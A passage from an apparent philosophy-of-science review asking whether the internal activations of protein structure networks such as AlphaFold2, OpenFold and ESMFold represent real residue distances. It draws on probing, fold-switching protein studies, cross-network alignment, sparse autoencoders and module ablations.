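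No published study appears to have compared activations with predicted and experimental distances in this way, although suitable proteins exist. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) reports that AlphaFold gives human pro-interleukin-18 the shape of interleukin-18, the signalling protein that cells cut from it, although the two have different shapes. *Expanding Protein Structure Prediction into Conformational State Space* (2026) reports that the predictions of AlphaFold2, AlphaFold3 and BioEmu, a network that generates many shapes per protein, were all more than 20 Å from the observed structure of pro-interleukin-18. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* adds BCCIPα, a human protein with a very different fold from its close relative BCCIPβ, and an ancestral protein related to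 regulators of transcription. In all three cases, the training set contained a relative with a different fold.

### Distances that the predicted structure leaves out

Li, Zhu and Song (2026), in *Predicting the alternative conformation of a known protein structure*, came closest to running the missing test. They studied 20 proteins that laboratories have solved in two different shapes. They gave AlphaFold2 a full alignment, switched recycling off, and searched the distogram for pairs of residues whose distance distribution had two peaks, meaning that the network predicted two separate distances as likely. For each protein, they removed the peaks that matched one known shape and checked whether the rest matched the other.

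For adenylate kinase, an enzyme that closes around the molecules it acts on, the predicted structure was 1.6 Å from the closed shape and 5.7 Å from the open one. AlphaFold2's distogram nevertheless contained 386 two-peak signals that correctly indicated a change between the shapes, and 3 that did not. The proportion of correct signals averaged 73% over the 20 proteins, ranging from about 30% to 100%. Li and colleagues then used the extracted distances to guide models from one shape towards the other in Rosetta, a physics-based modelling program. The best-scored model was closer to the target shape than to the starting one for 17 of 20 proteins in one direction and 14 of 20 in the other.

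The distogram head is a single linear map, so the second distance must be readable from the pair array itself. This counts against the view that the array concerns only the output, since the output has one distance for each pair. However, the structure module does not use the distogram. It could read a different direction of the array that holds only the distance it will produce, so the same 128 numbers might represent the real protein in some directions and the network's prediction in others.

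The result also does not establish that the second peak reflects the real protein. Most of the 20 proteins were in AlphaFold2's training set, so the peaks could come from structures that the network learned. Two exceptions were the transporters ZnT8 and ASCT2, for which the training data had no close match to the target shape. About 61 to 63% of their signals were correct, compared with 99% for adenylate kinase. Li and colleagues also used the least confident of AlphaFold2's five models for each protein, because it gave the most signals of the other shape. They skipped recycling, which tends to settle the network on one shape.

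Lee, Kalicki and colleagues (2026), in *ConforNets*, produced alternative protein shapes by scaling and shifting each channel of the pair array by learned amounts before OpenFold3's Pairformer. A transformation trained on one protein could induce the same change of shape across its family. The later steps can therefore build shapes that the network does not normally output, but the experiment does not show that the unaltered array contained them. *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes* (2026), which perturbs the weights instead, also leaves open where AlphaFold2 keeps such information.

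### Proteins with two folds

Fold-switching proteins are a harder test, because part of the chain rearranges completely, for example from helices to strands. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, tested 92 of them, each with both folds in the public archive before the latest AlphaFold2 was trained. They counted a method as successful on a protein only if it predicted both folds. Besides the standard networks, they tried two methods that alter the alignment. SPEACH_AF replaces selected columns with alanine, and AF-cluster, by Wayment-Steele and colleagues, groups the sequences by similarity and runs AlphaFold2 on each group.

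| Method | Proteins with both folds found, out of 92 |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold2, with and without templates | 11 |
| AlphaFold2 for complexes | 12 |
| AlphaFold3 | 7 |
| SPEACH_AF | 7 |
| AF-cluster | 18 |
| All methods together | 32 |

The methods took more than 280,000 predictions to reach the total of 32. In about as many further predictions for seven proteins outside the training sets, they found the alternative fold of only one. One of the six failures was the designed protein Sa1, but a later method, AFsample2, found the fold they missed. Another was BCCIPα, whose structure comes from a complex with another protein, so on its own it might have the fold that AlphaFold predicts.

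These results are evidence against the view that the states represent couplings. An earlier analysis found couplings specific to each fold in the alignments of 56 of the 92 proteins, yet the AlphaFold2-based methods missed one of the folds for 35 of these 56. If the pair array represented the couplings and the later steps only turned them into a shape, both folds should have appeared more often. But Chakravarty and colleagues examined predictions, not activations, so the array may have represented the second fold's couplings without the later steps using them. Li and colleagues' two-peak distograms suggest that this can happen for less drastic changes.

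RfaH, a bacterial protein that regulates transcription, has a domain that is helical until RfaH binds its partners and then becomes a beta sheet. Without recycling, AlphaFold2 predicted the sheet, and with each further pass the domain became more helical. Feeding the alignment from each pass into a fresh run without recycling always gave the sheet, so the alignment supported the sheet even though the final prediction was helical. The pair array may still have agreed with the final prediction, because recycling updates the array too, and by the last pass it may have held helical distances.

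Chakravarty and colleagues also gave AlphaFold2 the sequence of this domain alone, with no related sequences. All 25 predictions were helical, although in experiments the isolated domain forms a sheet. The predictions matched the domain's shape within the whole protein, a structure that was probably in the training set. If the pair array held the helical distances in these runs, those distances were wrong for the isolated domain but right for a structure that AlphaFold2 had learned. If we took the states to represent training structures, one of the network's clearest errors would count as a correct representation, which is a good reason to doubt that interpretation.

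AlphaFold3's error on XCL1, an immune protein, points to coupling instead. XCL1 can exist as a single chain or as a pair of chains with a different fold. AlphaFold3's predicted pair was more than 16 Å from the experimental one, but its contacts were nearly identical to those of the single chain. Chakravarty and colleagues infer that the network assigned couplings within one chain to contacts between two. In this case, a state would be right if it represented coupling but wrong if it represented distance.

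The network's confidence estimate correlates well with measured accuracy across ordinary proteins. This is some evidence that at least some states concern more than the output, since a state that concerned only the output could not carry information about accuracy. It does not settle the question, because confidence was a poor guide on fold-switching proteins. About 30% of all AF-cluster predictions matched neither known fold, but the share was nearly 70% among the highest-ranked predictions.

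### The dispute over sequence clustering

Wayment-Steele and colleagues attributed AF-cluster's successes to couplings between residues. In their view, a full alignment mixes evidence for both folds, and splitting it into groups separates that evidence. If so, the pair array would reflect whichever couplings were in the input.

Schafer, Chakravarty and colleagues (2024), in *Sequence clustering confounds AlphaFold2*, replied that random samples of the alignment worked better than clusters. They also found that AF-cluster misidentified some single-fold relatives of KaiB, a bacterial circadian clock protein, as fold switchers. *ColabFold predicts alternative protein structures from single sequences, coevolution unnecessary for AF-cluster* adds that many clusters had ten sequences or fewer, while earlier researchers had to combine many alignments, of hundreds to tens of thousands of sequences,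 to detect couplings for the second folds. Chakravarty and colleagues reproduced all of AF-cluster's KaiB predictions from single sequences, which contain no couplings.

Critics argue that AlphaFold2 associates a sequence with a structure from its training set. Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, tested this with CFold, which has AlphaFold2's architecture but was trained on fewer structures. Sequence clustering gave no successful predictions for alternative folds absent from CFold's training set. Lee, Schafer and colleagues (2025), in *Large-scale predictions of alternative protein conformations by AlphaFold2-based sequence association*, built the CF-random method on the same idea, and it outperformed the methods that assume coupling.

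*SF-Cluster* (2026) is a more recent defence of the alignment. It selects sequences by estimates of local strain in the protein and tests whether the selected alignments also work in another network. Boltz-1 found the alternative shape for none of ten proteins from single sequences, four with the selected alignments, and three with random alignments of the same size. Related sequences evidently matter, but a difference of one protein is no evidence that selecting them by strain helps (p = 1.0). The test also does not show that Boltz-1 uses couplings between positions. A few related sequences could help it recognise a familiar fold, as Feldman and Skolnick's results with ten-sequence alignments suggest for AlphaFold3.

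The dispute over how the states arise does not settle what they represent. Someone who remembers the distance between two towns from an old map still has a belief about the towns, which becomes false if the road between them is rerouted. Similarly, states derived from memorised structures could represent distances in the real protein, and the failures outside the training set would then be misrepresentations. The critics' evidence does weaken the claim that the states reliably track real distances in proteins unlike those in the training set.

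### Regions with no fixed structure

Many proteins contain stretches that never settle into one shape. Residues 20 and 60 in such a stretch might be 15 Å apart at one moment and 40 Å the next, so there is no single real distance for a state to represent. Laboratories usually cannot determine the positions of these residues and leave them out of the published structure, so the training loss has nothing to compare with the network's predictions for them. Yet the network outputs coordinates for every residue, and the pair array has an entry for every pair.

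Whether the entries for disordered stretches are meaningful or correct depends on which distance they concern. If it is the output distance, they are as meaningful as any others. If it is the distance in a solved structure, most have no correct value, though some disordered stretches fold when they bind a partner, and a state could then concern the bound shape. If it is the real distance, a state that indicates exactly 6 Å is wrong, but one that spreads probability over a wide range could be right. A distogram can express such a range, unlike a single set of coordinates. Researchers could measure whether the distograms for disordered stretches match the actual range of distances between residues, which would help determine whether the states concern the real protein or the network's prediction.

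### Networks whose activations can be exchanged

Similarities between networks suggest another argument that the states concern real proteins. Lu and colleagues compared the pair arrays of ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1 for the same proteins. They first rescaled each array so that its activations varied equally in every direction. They then looked for the rotation Q that best turned one network's array into the other's:

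minimise ‖Z_A Q − Z_B‖², subject to QᵀQ = I

Corresponding rows of Z_A and Z_B hold the two networks' rescaled vectors for the same pair of residues. A rotation cannot stretch or discard directions, so it is less likely than a general linear map to fit by accident. When the correspondence between residue pairs was shuffled as a control, two more flexible methods still reached an R² of 0.1 to 0.25, while the rotation scored zero or below.

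With the correct correspondence, the fit was poor at block 0, improved quickly between blocks 5 and 15, and then levelled off. R² on test data reached about 0.9 between ESMFold and OpenFold, 0.8 to 0.9 between OpenFold and Boltz-1, and 0.7 to 0.8 between ESMFold and Boltz-1.

They also rotated the pair entries for a hairpin from one network into another network's space and wrote them into the second network's pair entries for a helical protein at a single block. In ESMFold, hairpins formed in about 22% of cases when the entries came from ESMFold itself, 15 to 17% when they came from OpenFold and about 10% when they came from Boltz-1. From ESMFold to OpenFold, the rate peaked at 11%. In all six directions, the exchange worked only between about blocks 25 and 40 of the receiving network.

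A realist could argue that these networks would be unlikely to arrive at interchangeable states unless they all tracked the geometry of real proteins. The argument resembles the "Platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues (2024), that large models of different kinds become more alike because they approximate one underlying reality. Landau and Keren reply that alignment between networks cannot settle what their states represent, since two networks that both confused dogs with horses would still align. A claim about what a network represents needs an account of which states carry that content, how they contribute to success and failure, and how the rest of the system uses them.

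They take their point about chance correlations from Gröger and colleagues (2026), who corrected for these correlations, which increase as models grow. Much of the alignment reported for large models then disappeared, and only more modest, local similarities remained. This objection has little force against Lu and colleagues' result, because the shuffled controls would have revealed chance alignment, and activations that matched only by chance would not produce hairpins in another network.

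The objection about content is much stronger, because the three networks learned largely from the same archive of structures and each had a loss that rewarded readable distances. Shared training would make their arrays similar whether the states concerned real distances, solved structures or planned outputs. It would also give the networks the same errors. For example, AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold3 produce similar wrong structures for BCCIPα and pro-interleukin-18, so agreement between networks does not guarantee that they are right.

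The exchange experiment supplies part of what Landau and Keren ask for, because the transplanted states have the same effect on later steps in a different network. On a theory like Millikan's, this is a reason to assign them the same content in both networks. But if the networks shared conventions, the exchange could work whether the states were plans for the predicted structure or descriptions of the real protein. A more informative test would compare the arrays on proteins that one network predicts correctly and another does not. If the arrays still matched closely for residue pairs that the two networks place at different distances, the states could not simply be plans for each network's output.

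## Whether content can be assigned when activations are distributed

The question of whether a state is about the real protein or the network's prediction only makes sense if there is a definite state to ask about, such as one indicating that residues 20 and 60 are 6 Å apart. In AlphaFold2's pair array, that state is a pattern over 128 numbers, each of which probably contributes to other patterns too. Some philosophers doubt that activations like these divide into parts with their own contents.

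### Local and distributed codes

A unit is a single number in an activation vector. In a local code, each unit stands for one thing. The distogram's output is a local code, since each of its 64 scores is for one range of distances. In a distributed code, each thing corresponds to a pattern over several units, and each unit belongs to several patterns.

Suppose a pair array had only two units, z₁ and z₂, for each pair of residues, and represented distance along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The distance in ångströms would then be 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂. The perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6), might represent some other property, such as how strongly the two side chains attract each other.

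| Residue pair | z₁ | z₂ | Distance, 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂ | Attraction, 0.8z₁ − 0.6z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 8 | 10 Å | 0 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 6 Å | 3 |
| C | 11 | 8 | 13 Å | 4 |

Pairs A and B have the same z₁ but different distances, and A and C have the same z₂ but different distances, so neither unit alone determines distance. A weighted sum of the two determines it exactly. If distance and attraction are independent and have equal variance, z₁ alone accounts for 36% of the variation in distance and z₂ for 64%. A researcher who examined one unit at a time would find two mediocre indicators of distance and miss the weighted sum.

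Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, calls a code trivially distributed if it is a local code with rotated axes. Distance could be distributed this way in the pair array, because training puts little pressure on the network to align it with a single unit. Almost every step that reads the array multiplies it by a learned matrix, and changes in those matrices could compensate for a change of axes.

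Olah distinguishes two other ideas that people call distributed representation. In composition, each property has its own direction and the properties combine freely, as distance and attraction do in the table. In superposition, a network packs more properties into a vector than the vector has units. For example, two units can hold three directions 120 degrees apart. If only one property is present, with strength 1, the readings along the other two directions are −0.5, and a later step can discard negative values. If two are present, each with strength 1, the reading along each of their directions is 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore suits properties that rarely occur together, and it suits distance badly because every pair of residues has a distance.

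Olah also warns that a linear probe can detect a property for which the network has no feature. If a network had one unit for red circles, another for red squares, and so on for every combination of colour and shape, a probe could detect red by adding up the units for red shapes. The pair array might likewise have separate directions for "paired strands 5 Å apart" and "packed helices 9 Å apart", which a probe could combine into an accurate distance. Training a probe only on pairs within sheets and testing it on pairs between helices would help distinguish this code from one with a general direction for distance.

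### Duede's argument

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, denies that we generally have good reason to assign contents to a network's parts. The original version concluded that deep networks are best understood as highly idealised models. The revision of March 2025 concludes instead that their capacity to represent is "largely global, rather than decomposable into stable, local subrepresentations". The argument runs roughly as follows:

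1. A trained network represents its target in the relational sense, as a scientific model does.
2. To represent the target through its parts as well, the network would need parts that each stand for some aspect of the target and keep that content from one input to the next.
3. Because the network's activations are distributed, we have no good reason to think that it has such parts.
4. So, as far as we can tell, the network represents its target mainly as a whole.

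Duede opposes the argument from composition, which holds that a neural network represents the world because it consists of layers whose contents engineers call representations. Applied to AlphaFold2, the argument would be that the pair array is a representation and AlphaFold2 therefore represents proteins. This confuses two senses of the word. A state that stands in for something during the network's processing (the functional sense) is not thereby part of a model that represents the protein for scientists (the relational sense).

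When activations are distributed, the content of a whole pattern cannot be composed from the contents of single units, whichever of two things "distributed" means. It can mean that each content is spread over many units, so single units have no contents of their own to compose. It can also mean that each unit takes part in many contents, so a unit's contribution is not fixed but depends on the activity of the others.

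The relational claim is easy to grant for AlphaFold2, since scientists use its predictions to reason about proteins. The requirement of stable parts is also reasonable. The weak step is inferring from distributed units that there are no stable parts. In the two-unit example, distribution holds on both readings, yet distance has its own direction. The argument therefore also needs the premise that directions are not stable parts. Duede concludes only that we lack good reason to believe in local contents "in general", so evidence about a particular kind of network could still give us reason to believe in them there.

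### Whether a direction is a stable part

A direction that represents distance should do so across proteins. This holds at OpenFold's last block, where the linear probe of Khire and colleagues decoded distances accurately in unfamiliar proteins with a single set of weights. It could not have done this if what the directions represent changed with context.

It is less certain that the direction representing distance stays the same from block to block. Khire and colleagues fitted a new probe at each block, as did Lu and colleagues, so the direction could change between block 18 and block 47 without lowering any probe's score. Each block adds to the array instead of overwriting it, so a direction can persist but need not. Applying the probe weights from block 47 to the activations at block 18 would show how much the direction persists.

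It is also unclear which direction should count as the part. Suppose the network writes distance d along (0.6, 0.8) as before, but writes the attraction c along (1, 0), which is not at right angles to it:

z = d·(0.6, 0.8) + c·(1, 0)

A probe that recovers d without interference from c must ignore z₁ and multiply z₂ by 1.25, so it reads distance along (0, 1), although the network writes it along (0.6, 0.8). Moving the vector by 4 along (0, 1) raises the distance by 5 Å but also lowers the attraction by 3. So steering along a probe's direction, as Lu and colleagues did, can change other properties as well as distance. Neander's theory would favour the direction along which distance is written as the vehicle, and Millikan's the one along which it is read. The two coincide only if the network writes its properties in perpendicular directions.

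Retraining a network from different random weights could move the direction that encodes distance from (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.28, 0.96). This changes which numbers carry the content, but a linear map, in this case a rotation, translates one code into the other without changing how far apart the activations are. The rotations that Lu and colleagues fitted between ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1 suggest that most of the difference between their pair arrays is of this harmless kind. The rest could be information that only one network represents, or a difference that no linear map can remove.

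Those three networks differ in design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of retraining. AlphaFold2 and OpenFold would make a cleaner test, because they share an architecture and their developers trained them separately. On present evidence, Duede's doubt about stability is right for single units but probably wrong for directions, provided that representations count as stable when they differ only by a linear transformation.

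### An address for every pair of residues

Many of the standard examples in this debate come from image classifiers. In a convolutional classifier, a unit corresponds to a patch of the image, but the architecture does not determine which object the unit concerns, because a dog can appear in any patch. In the pair array, by contrast, entry (20, 60) corresponds to residues 20 and 60 in every protein long enough to have them.

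The index of an entry can therefore identify a pair of residues, such as 20 and 60, while the pattern in the entry represents their distance, such as 6 Å. The same pattern at entry (20, 80) would represent residues 20 and 80 as 6 Å apart. The distogram head relies on this simple form of composition, because it applies the same linear map to every entry and training compares each result with the distance between that entry's residues.

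However, the architecture determines only which pair of residues each entry is indexed by. A network with random weights also has an entry (20, 60), but that entry doesn't represent distance. The triangle updates also mix information between entries, so in the middle blocks (20, 60) could hold information about residue 20 and some third residue. The distogram loss trains each entry to encode the distance between its own two residues, but only at the end of the trunk.

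Lu and colleagues could produce a donor protein's motif in one region by replacing only the array's entries for that region. If the array represented a fold only as a whole, as a catalogue number would, changing a few entries should do nothing or change the fold unpredictably. The result therefore favours the view that parts of the array have their own contents. But the entries do not work independently, since Suzuki and Amagasa gained nothing by scaling only the pairs whose distance differs between two known shapes.

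### Units, directions and the whole array

The claim that a network represents distance can be about single units, directions in activation space, or the whole array of activations, and evidence for one version need not support the others.

The claim about single units is the least plausible. Parsan and colleagues note that Simon and Zou had earlier found, in the ESM-2 language model, that combinations of units matched known biological concepts far better than individual neurons did. A unit of the pair array may correlate with distance, as z₁ and z₂ do above, without having distance as its content.

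The claim that a direction within an entry represents the distance between that entry's residues has much better support, at least in the late blocks, where probes recover distance and steering has roughly the predicted effect. Both kinds of evidence matter because a probe can find a direction along which steering doesn't have the predicted effect, as Jedryszek and colleagues found for strands in Boltz-1.

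The whole array could have content that no single entry has. A beta sheet, for instance, depends on many residue pairs at once. If the entries represent distances and the network uses the relations between them, the array can represent a fold by composition, which Duede finds no general reason to expect. Distances do not determine handedness, so the array would need other directions to represent it.

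Freeborn's view in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* is almost the opposite of Duede's. It holds that networks by default use disconnected components that each work locally, because training usually finds a patchwork of solutions first and there is little pressure to unify them once predictions are good enough. A folding network might then have one code for neighbours in the chain and another for distant residues. The success of a single shared probe is evidence against a complete patchwork, but it doesn't rule out a separate code for contacts, because distant pairs dominate R².

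Duede's thesis may also hold for the weights. Any representation of a distance in ORF8 would be in the activations, but what AlphaFold2 has learned about how sequences relate to structures in general is in its weights. Probing and patching don't divide the weights into parts that each represent a separate fact, such as the usual spacing of strands in a sheet.

### Idealised models and concept proxies

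Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, reaches a more favourable conclusion by using a different theory of representation. She adopts the philosopher James Nguyen's view that a model can represent something it doesn't resemble if a suitable interpretation turns facts about the model into true claims about its target. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which counters move around a checkerboard, can therefore represent cities even though it resembles no real one. Similarly, a colour-inverted photograph of Barack Obama has the same content as the original for anyone who knows to invert it.

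On this account, content can be assigned even when activations are distributed. A linear probe is the kind of interpretation the account requires, because it turns the numbers for a residue pair into a distance. A retrained network needs a different probe. Sullivan accepts that some low-level internals may represent nothing, as long as high-level facts about the model translate into claims about the target.

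The account is too permissive to settle whether the network itself uses distances. A sufficiently elaborate interpretation could compute the distances itself, as a powerful probe can, and the content would then depend on what researchers are able to extract. Sullivan also points out that interpretability methods are themselves idealised models and may fail. A linear probe, for example, idealises everything that later blocks do with the array as one weighted sum.

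Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, is more doubtful, and uses AlphaFold2 as an example. Boge distinguishes being a representation, as a scientific model is, from having representations, as an animal does. Researchers do not use a network's weights to stand for anything in the protein, so the weights are not representations in the way that the terms of a scientific model are. People's ability to interpret activations does not show that the activations already had a meaning.

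Boge's main evidence comes from a network that generates images. Bau and colleagues found units in it that matched trees, and setting those units to zero removed the trees from the pictures. Other units produced greyish-violet smudges in pictures of bedrooms. No person would connect beds with smudges, so Boge infers that the network had learned which pixels occur together, not what a bed is. Boge calls units like these "functional concept proxies", meaning that they play the same causal role as a concept in some set of tasks but fail to in some task outside that set.

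Distance states in a folding network could well be proxies in this sense. They play roughly the role of a concept of distance when the network folds natural proteins, but strong steering can produce structures with overlapping atoms, which a person who grasped the concept would rule out. Still, a state can have content without amounting to a concept. Boge requires that a concept combine with others and grow richer through new connections, but a thermometer can be wrong about the temperature without having any concept of heat.

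The objection that the states have no content at all is also weaker here than for image generators. Boge argues that the correctness conditions of a network's learned patterns reduce to reaching a low training loss. An image generator's loss depends on whether its pictures pass for real ones and is not defined in terms of beds or trees. But the distogram loss compares each entry of the last pair array with a distance, so the condition for a low loss is itself about distances.

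### Breaking activations into sparse features

With sparse autoencoders, which Liu and colleagues used on ESMFold's trunk, researchers can look for the parts of a distributed code without deciding in advance what they stand for. *PairSAE* (2026), which applies the method to pair representations, gives the usual form, where x is an activation vector, h the longer list of features and x̂ the vector rebuilt from them:

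h = σ(Ex + b), x̂ = Dh + b′

Here E and D are learned matrices, b and b′ are learned constants, and σ sets most features to zero, for instance by keeping only the largest few. Training makes x̂ as close as possible to x. Each column of D is a direction in the original activations, and researchers hope each corresponds to one property. In the earlier example of three directions packed into two units, an autoencoder with three features could recover all three directions.

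Parsan and colleagues used 10 million protein sequences to train such autoencoders on the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2, which feeds ESMFold. Their dictionaries had 20,480 features, with about 100 active for each residue. Since ESMFold needs little from the language model beyond its final layer, they tested the features by replacing that layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and removing the others. The average backbone error was 3.2 Å, compared with 2.9 Å for the unaltered layer. As few as 8 to 32 active features per residue gave reasonable structures.

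Some predicted structures changed a lot despite these averages. The structures predicted from the reconstruction differed from those predicted from the original layer by 3.1 Å on average, with a standard deviation of 4.4 Å, so the discarded part of the activations evidently mattered a good deal for some proteins.

To interpret the features, Parsan and colleagues compared them with 476 kinds of annotation in the expert-curated database Swiss-Prot. They scored each match by F1, which combines the share of a feature's active residues that have the annotation with the share of annotated regions that the feature finds. Features reached an F1 above 0.5 for 233 annotations (49%). An autoencoder on a much smaller ESM-2 matched 72 or 95, depending on its design. Most of the matched annotations were protein domains. About 76% of domains had a match, but only 5 or 6 of 37 short motifs did. Many features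 may therefore recognise protein families, which would be little evidence that they represent geometry.

Parsan and colleagues also steered a feature that tracked how strongly residues avoid water in myoglobin, the protein that stores oxygen in muscle. Reducing the feature increased the surface that the predicted structure exposes to water by 31.5%, from about 8,370 to 11,009 square ångströms, even when ESMFold received the correct sequence. This shows that a feature can affect the predicted structure in a way that fits what it tracks, but the test covered only one property in one protein, and they grant that a supervised linear probe might have done as well.

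The features in ESM-2 each belong to a single residue, as do those in *FoldSAE* (2025), which treats each residue's vector separately in RFdiffusion, a network that designs new proteins. Such a feature might mark a residue as part of a helix, but distance is a relation between two residues. Liu and colleagues studied features of residue pairs in ESMFold's trunk and recovered distance slightly better from the features together than from the raw vector, but this does not show that any single feature represents distance.

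Sparse autoencoders may be a poor tool for finding a single direction that represents distance smoothly. Every pair of residues has a distance, so a distance feature would be active for nearly every pair, but the method favours features that are usually zero. The autoencoder could keep one feature that is nearly always active, or it could divide distance into ranges, with one feature for "about 6 Å" and another for "about 10 Å". In the second case, the method would make a smooth direction look like a local code.

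*bish-bash-fold*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, applied autoencoders to the diffusion modules of AlphaFold3 and Boltz-2 and tracked the features as the modules removed noise. Linear probes on the features predicted whether designed proteins would succeed in laboratory tests of expression, solubility, monomeric state and folding, the last measured optically. The probes were more accurate than pLDDT, but a probe on the raw activations might have been too, so the result does not show that the features are the network's natural parts. Because the diffusion modules come after the trunk, the result also does not establish what the pair array contains.

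Treating features as the stable parts that Duede doubts has a further problem. Parsan and colleagues warn that two autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features. The network is the same in both cases, so the instability comes from the method, but it makes a list of features from one run weak evidence about how the network itself divides its activations.

Naming features introduces a bias towards what biologists already know. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses Swiss-Prot annotations to help describe features automatically, and the motifs it identifies are already well characterised. Boge's "Actually Smart Hans" problem is that a network may succeed by using features for which humans have no concept. Such a feature could be a stable part of the code and affect the predicted structure, but a search through existing annotations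 would not label it.

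## Whether the Evoformer and its parts have assignable functions

Researchers assign functions to a folding network's modules as readily as they say what its activations represent. In the usual account of AlphaFold2, the triangle updates make distances consistent, the Evoformer builds the protein's geometry, and the structure module converts that geometry into 3D coordinates. Whether these claims about function are true depends partly on what "function" means.

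### Three notions of function

A module's function can be what its designers intended it to do. Jumper and colleagues intended the triangle updates to make the pair array consistent with a single structure. They developed the multiplicative update as a more symmetric replacement for triangle attention that needed less computation. A module's intended purpose explains why it is in the network, but the trained module may serve that purpose badly or do something else.

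The philosopher Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the whole system. A heart's function in circulation is to pump, because pumping helps explain how blood gets around the body. Its thumping sound contributes nothing to circulation but contributes to a doctor's ability to detect a faulty valve. On this view, a part has a function only relative to a capacity that someone wants to explain.

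Other philosophers, including Millikan and Neander, hold that a part's function is the effect for which selection preserved it. Animals have hearts because hearts pumped blood in their ancestors, so pumping is their function and the sound they make is a by-product. Training a network is an imperfect analogue of selection, because it adjusts the weights of every module at once and never discards one. Engineers discard modules when they compare designs and keep the more accurate one.

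A module's function can depend on whether it is judged by what training rewarded or by what it contributes to structure prediction. AlphaFold2's loss rewarded filling in missing amino acids in the multiple sequence alignment (MSA) as well as predicting structure. Some of what the late steps on the MSA array do may serve only to fill in amino acids. Those computations would have a function by the standard of training but contribute nothing to predicting a structure.

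### What an ablation can show

Each module in the trunk updates an array by x ← x + f(x), so researchers can ablate f in two ways. They can bypass it in a trained network, leaving x and all the other weights unchanged, or they can remove it before training, so that the other weights adapt to its absence. Bypassing shows whether that trained network relies on the module, while retraining shows whether a network of that design needs the module to learn the task. Answering Cummins's question about AlphaFold2 as it exists requires bypassing, but an engineer deciding whether to keep a module needs to retrain the network without it.

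A loss of accuracy after either kind of ablation does not by itself establish what the module does. The psychologist Richard Gregory made this point about brain damage in 1961 with the example of a radio. Removing a resistor may make the radio howl, but the resistor's function is not to suppress howling. Bypassing a module in a folding network also gives later blocks arrays unlike any they received in training, so their failure may be due more to the unfamiliar input than to the loss of the module's contribution.

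A module can also have a role even though removing it does no harm. Jumper and colleagues provide a clear example, although it concerns the input and not a module. They scored the CASP14 predictions by GDT, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much of a predicted chain lies close to its true position. Leaving out one sequence database, BFD, when building the alignments lowered the mean by 0.4 points, and leaving out another, MGnify, lowered it by 0.7. Leaving out both lowered it by 6.1. The interaction is

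Δ(A, B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B) = 6.1 − 0.4 − 0.7 = 5.0

where Δ is the loss of accuracy. Most of the loss appears only when neither database is available, because each can largely replace the other. Someone who had removed them one at a time would have concluded that neither mattered much.

Ablation is more informative when it causes specific damage. If bypassing the triangle updates made the decoded distances inconsistent with one another but left their average error unchanged, this would be good evidence that the updates keep the distances consistent. A general collapse of the predicted structure would be much weaker evidence of this.

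### Parts removed before training

Jumper and colleagues retrained AlphaFold2 without various parts. They tested each variant on 87 CASP14 domains and on 2,261 chains with few usable templates, and compared it with the average of three complete networks trained from different random starting points. A network with only one kind of triangle update was still highly accurate, though less so than one with both. Recycling and the extra training on predicted structures both contributed markedly to accuracy. *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* emphasises that removing invariant point attention from the structure module barely reduced accuracy as long as recycling stayed on.

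These results show that the parts overlap in function. Invariant point attention and recycling both refine a structure, and a network trained without one can evidently rely on the other. In the complete network, each part may still do what its designers intended, but no part is indispensable for that purpose.

The retrained variants also made coarse changes. One removed the triangle operations together with the biasing and gating of attention, so its results don't show which of the three removals caused the drop in accuracy.

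Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Protenix-Mini*, used both kinds of ablation on Protenix, an open-source AlphaFold3-style network. When they deleted the first 4 of its 48 Pairformer blocks, the mean lDDT within proteins, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.844 to 0.828. After they trained the remaining network for another 10,000 steps, the score recovered to 0.843. The deleted blocks had contributed to accuracy, but the other 44 could learn to make up almost all of the loss.

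Gong and colleagues also trained a much smaller network from scratch, with 16 Pairformer blocks instead of 48, a third of the original number of diffusion blocks and only two denoising steps. Its lDDT for whole complexes was 0.802, compared with 0.820 for the full network. So the task does not require 48 blocks with 48 different functions. The blocks of the full network may still have specialised, since a larger network can divide the same work among more blocks.

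### Parts bypassed in a trained network

Hayes and Krishnan (2025), in *Quantifying the Role of OpenFold Components in Protein Structure Prediction*, bypassed one type of module at a time in all 48 Evoformer blocks. They ran AlphaFold2's weights in OpenFold's code, without recycling, on 154 proteins that the intact network predicted with a TM-score above 0.7. They also set each array to zero just before the structure module. The table gives the effect on the TM-score against the experimental structure.

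| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Bypass the MSA transition | Median loss 0.829 |
| Bypass the pair transition | Median loss 0.765 |
| Bypass MSA column attention | Largest loss for any single type of attention |
| Bypass MSA row attention | Minor for most proteins |
| Bypass triangle attention | Minimal for most proteins |
| Bypass row and triangle attention together | Median loss 0.089 |
| Bypass the triangle multiplicative updates | Varies widely between proteins |
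| Bypass both kinds of triangle operation | Large loss |
| Set the pair array to zero | Large loss |
| Set the MSA array to zero | Small for most proteins, larger for long ones |

Bypassing the transitions caused the greatest damage, but this result is the least informative about function. The median loss in TM-score was 0.829, and because the score cannot exceed 1, at least half the proteins ended at 0.171 or below, about what two unrelated structures would score. The trunk has 96 transitions, and bypassing all 48 of one kind may push the arrays so far from their usual values that no later step can work. Such a large loss is compatible with almost any function the transitions might have.

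In both these results and those of Jumper and colleagues, triangle attention was largely dispensable when the multiplicative updates were present. But a network trained with triangle attention and no multiplicative updates was highly accurate, while bypassing the multiplicative updates in the trained AlphaFold2 badly damaged some of its predictions. AlphaFold2 therefore relies on the multiplicative updates more than a network of its kind has to. In Cummins's sense, they have a role in AlphaFold2 that triangle attention could have had if training had gone differently.

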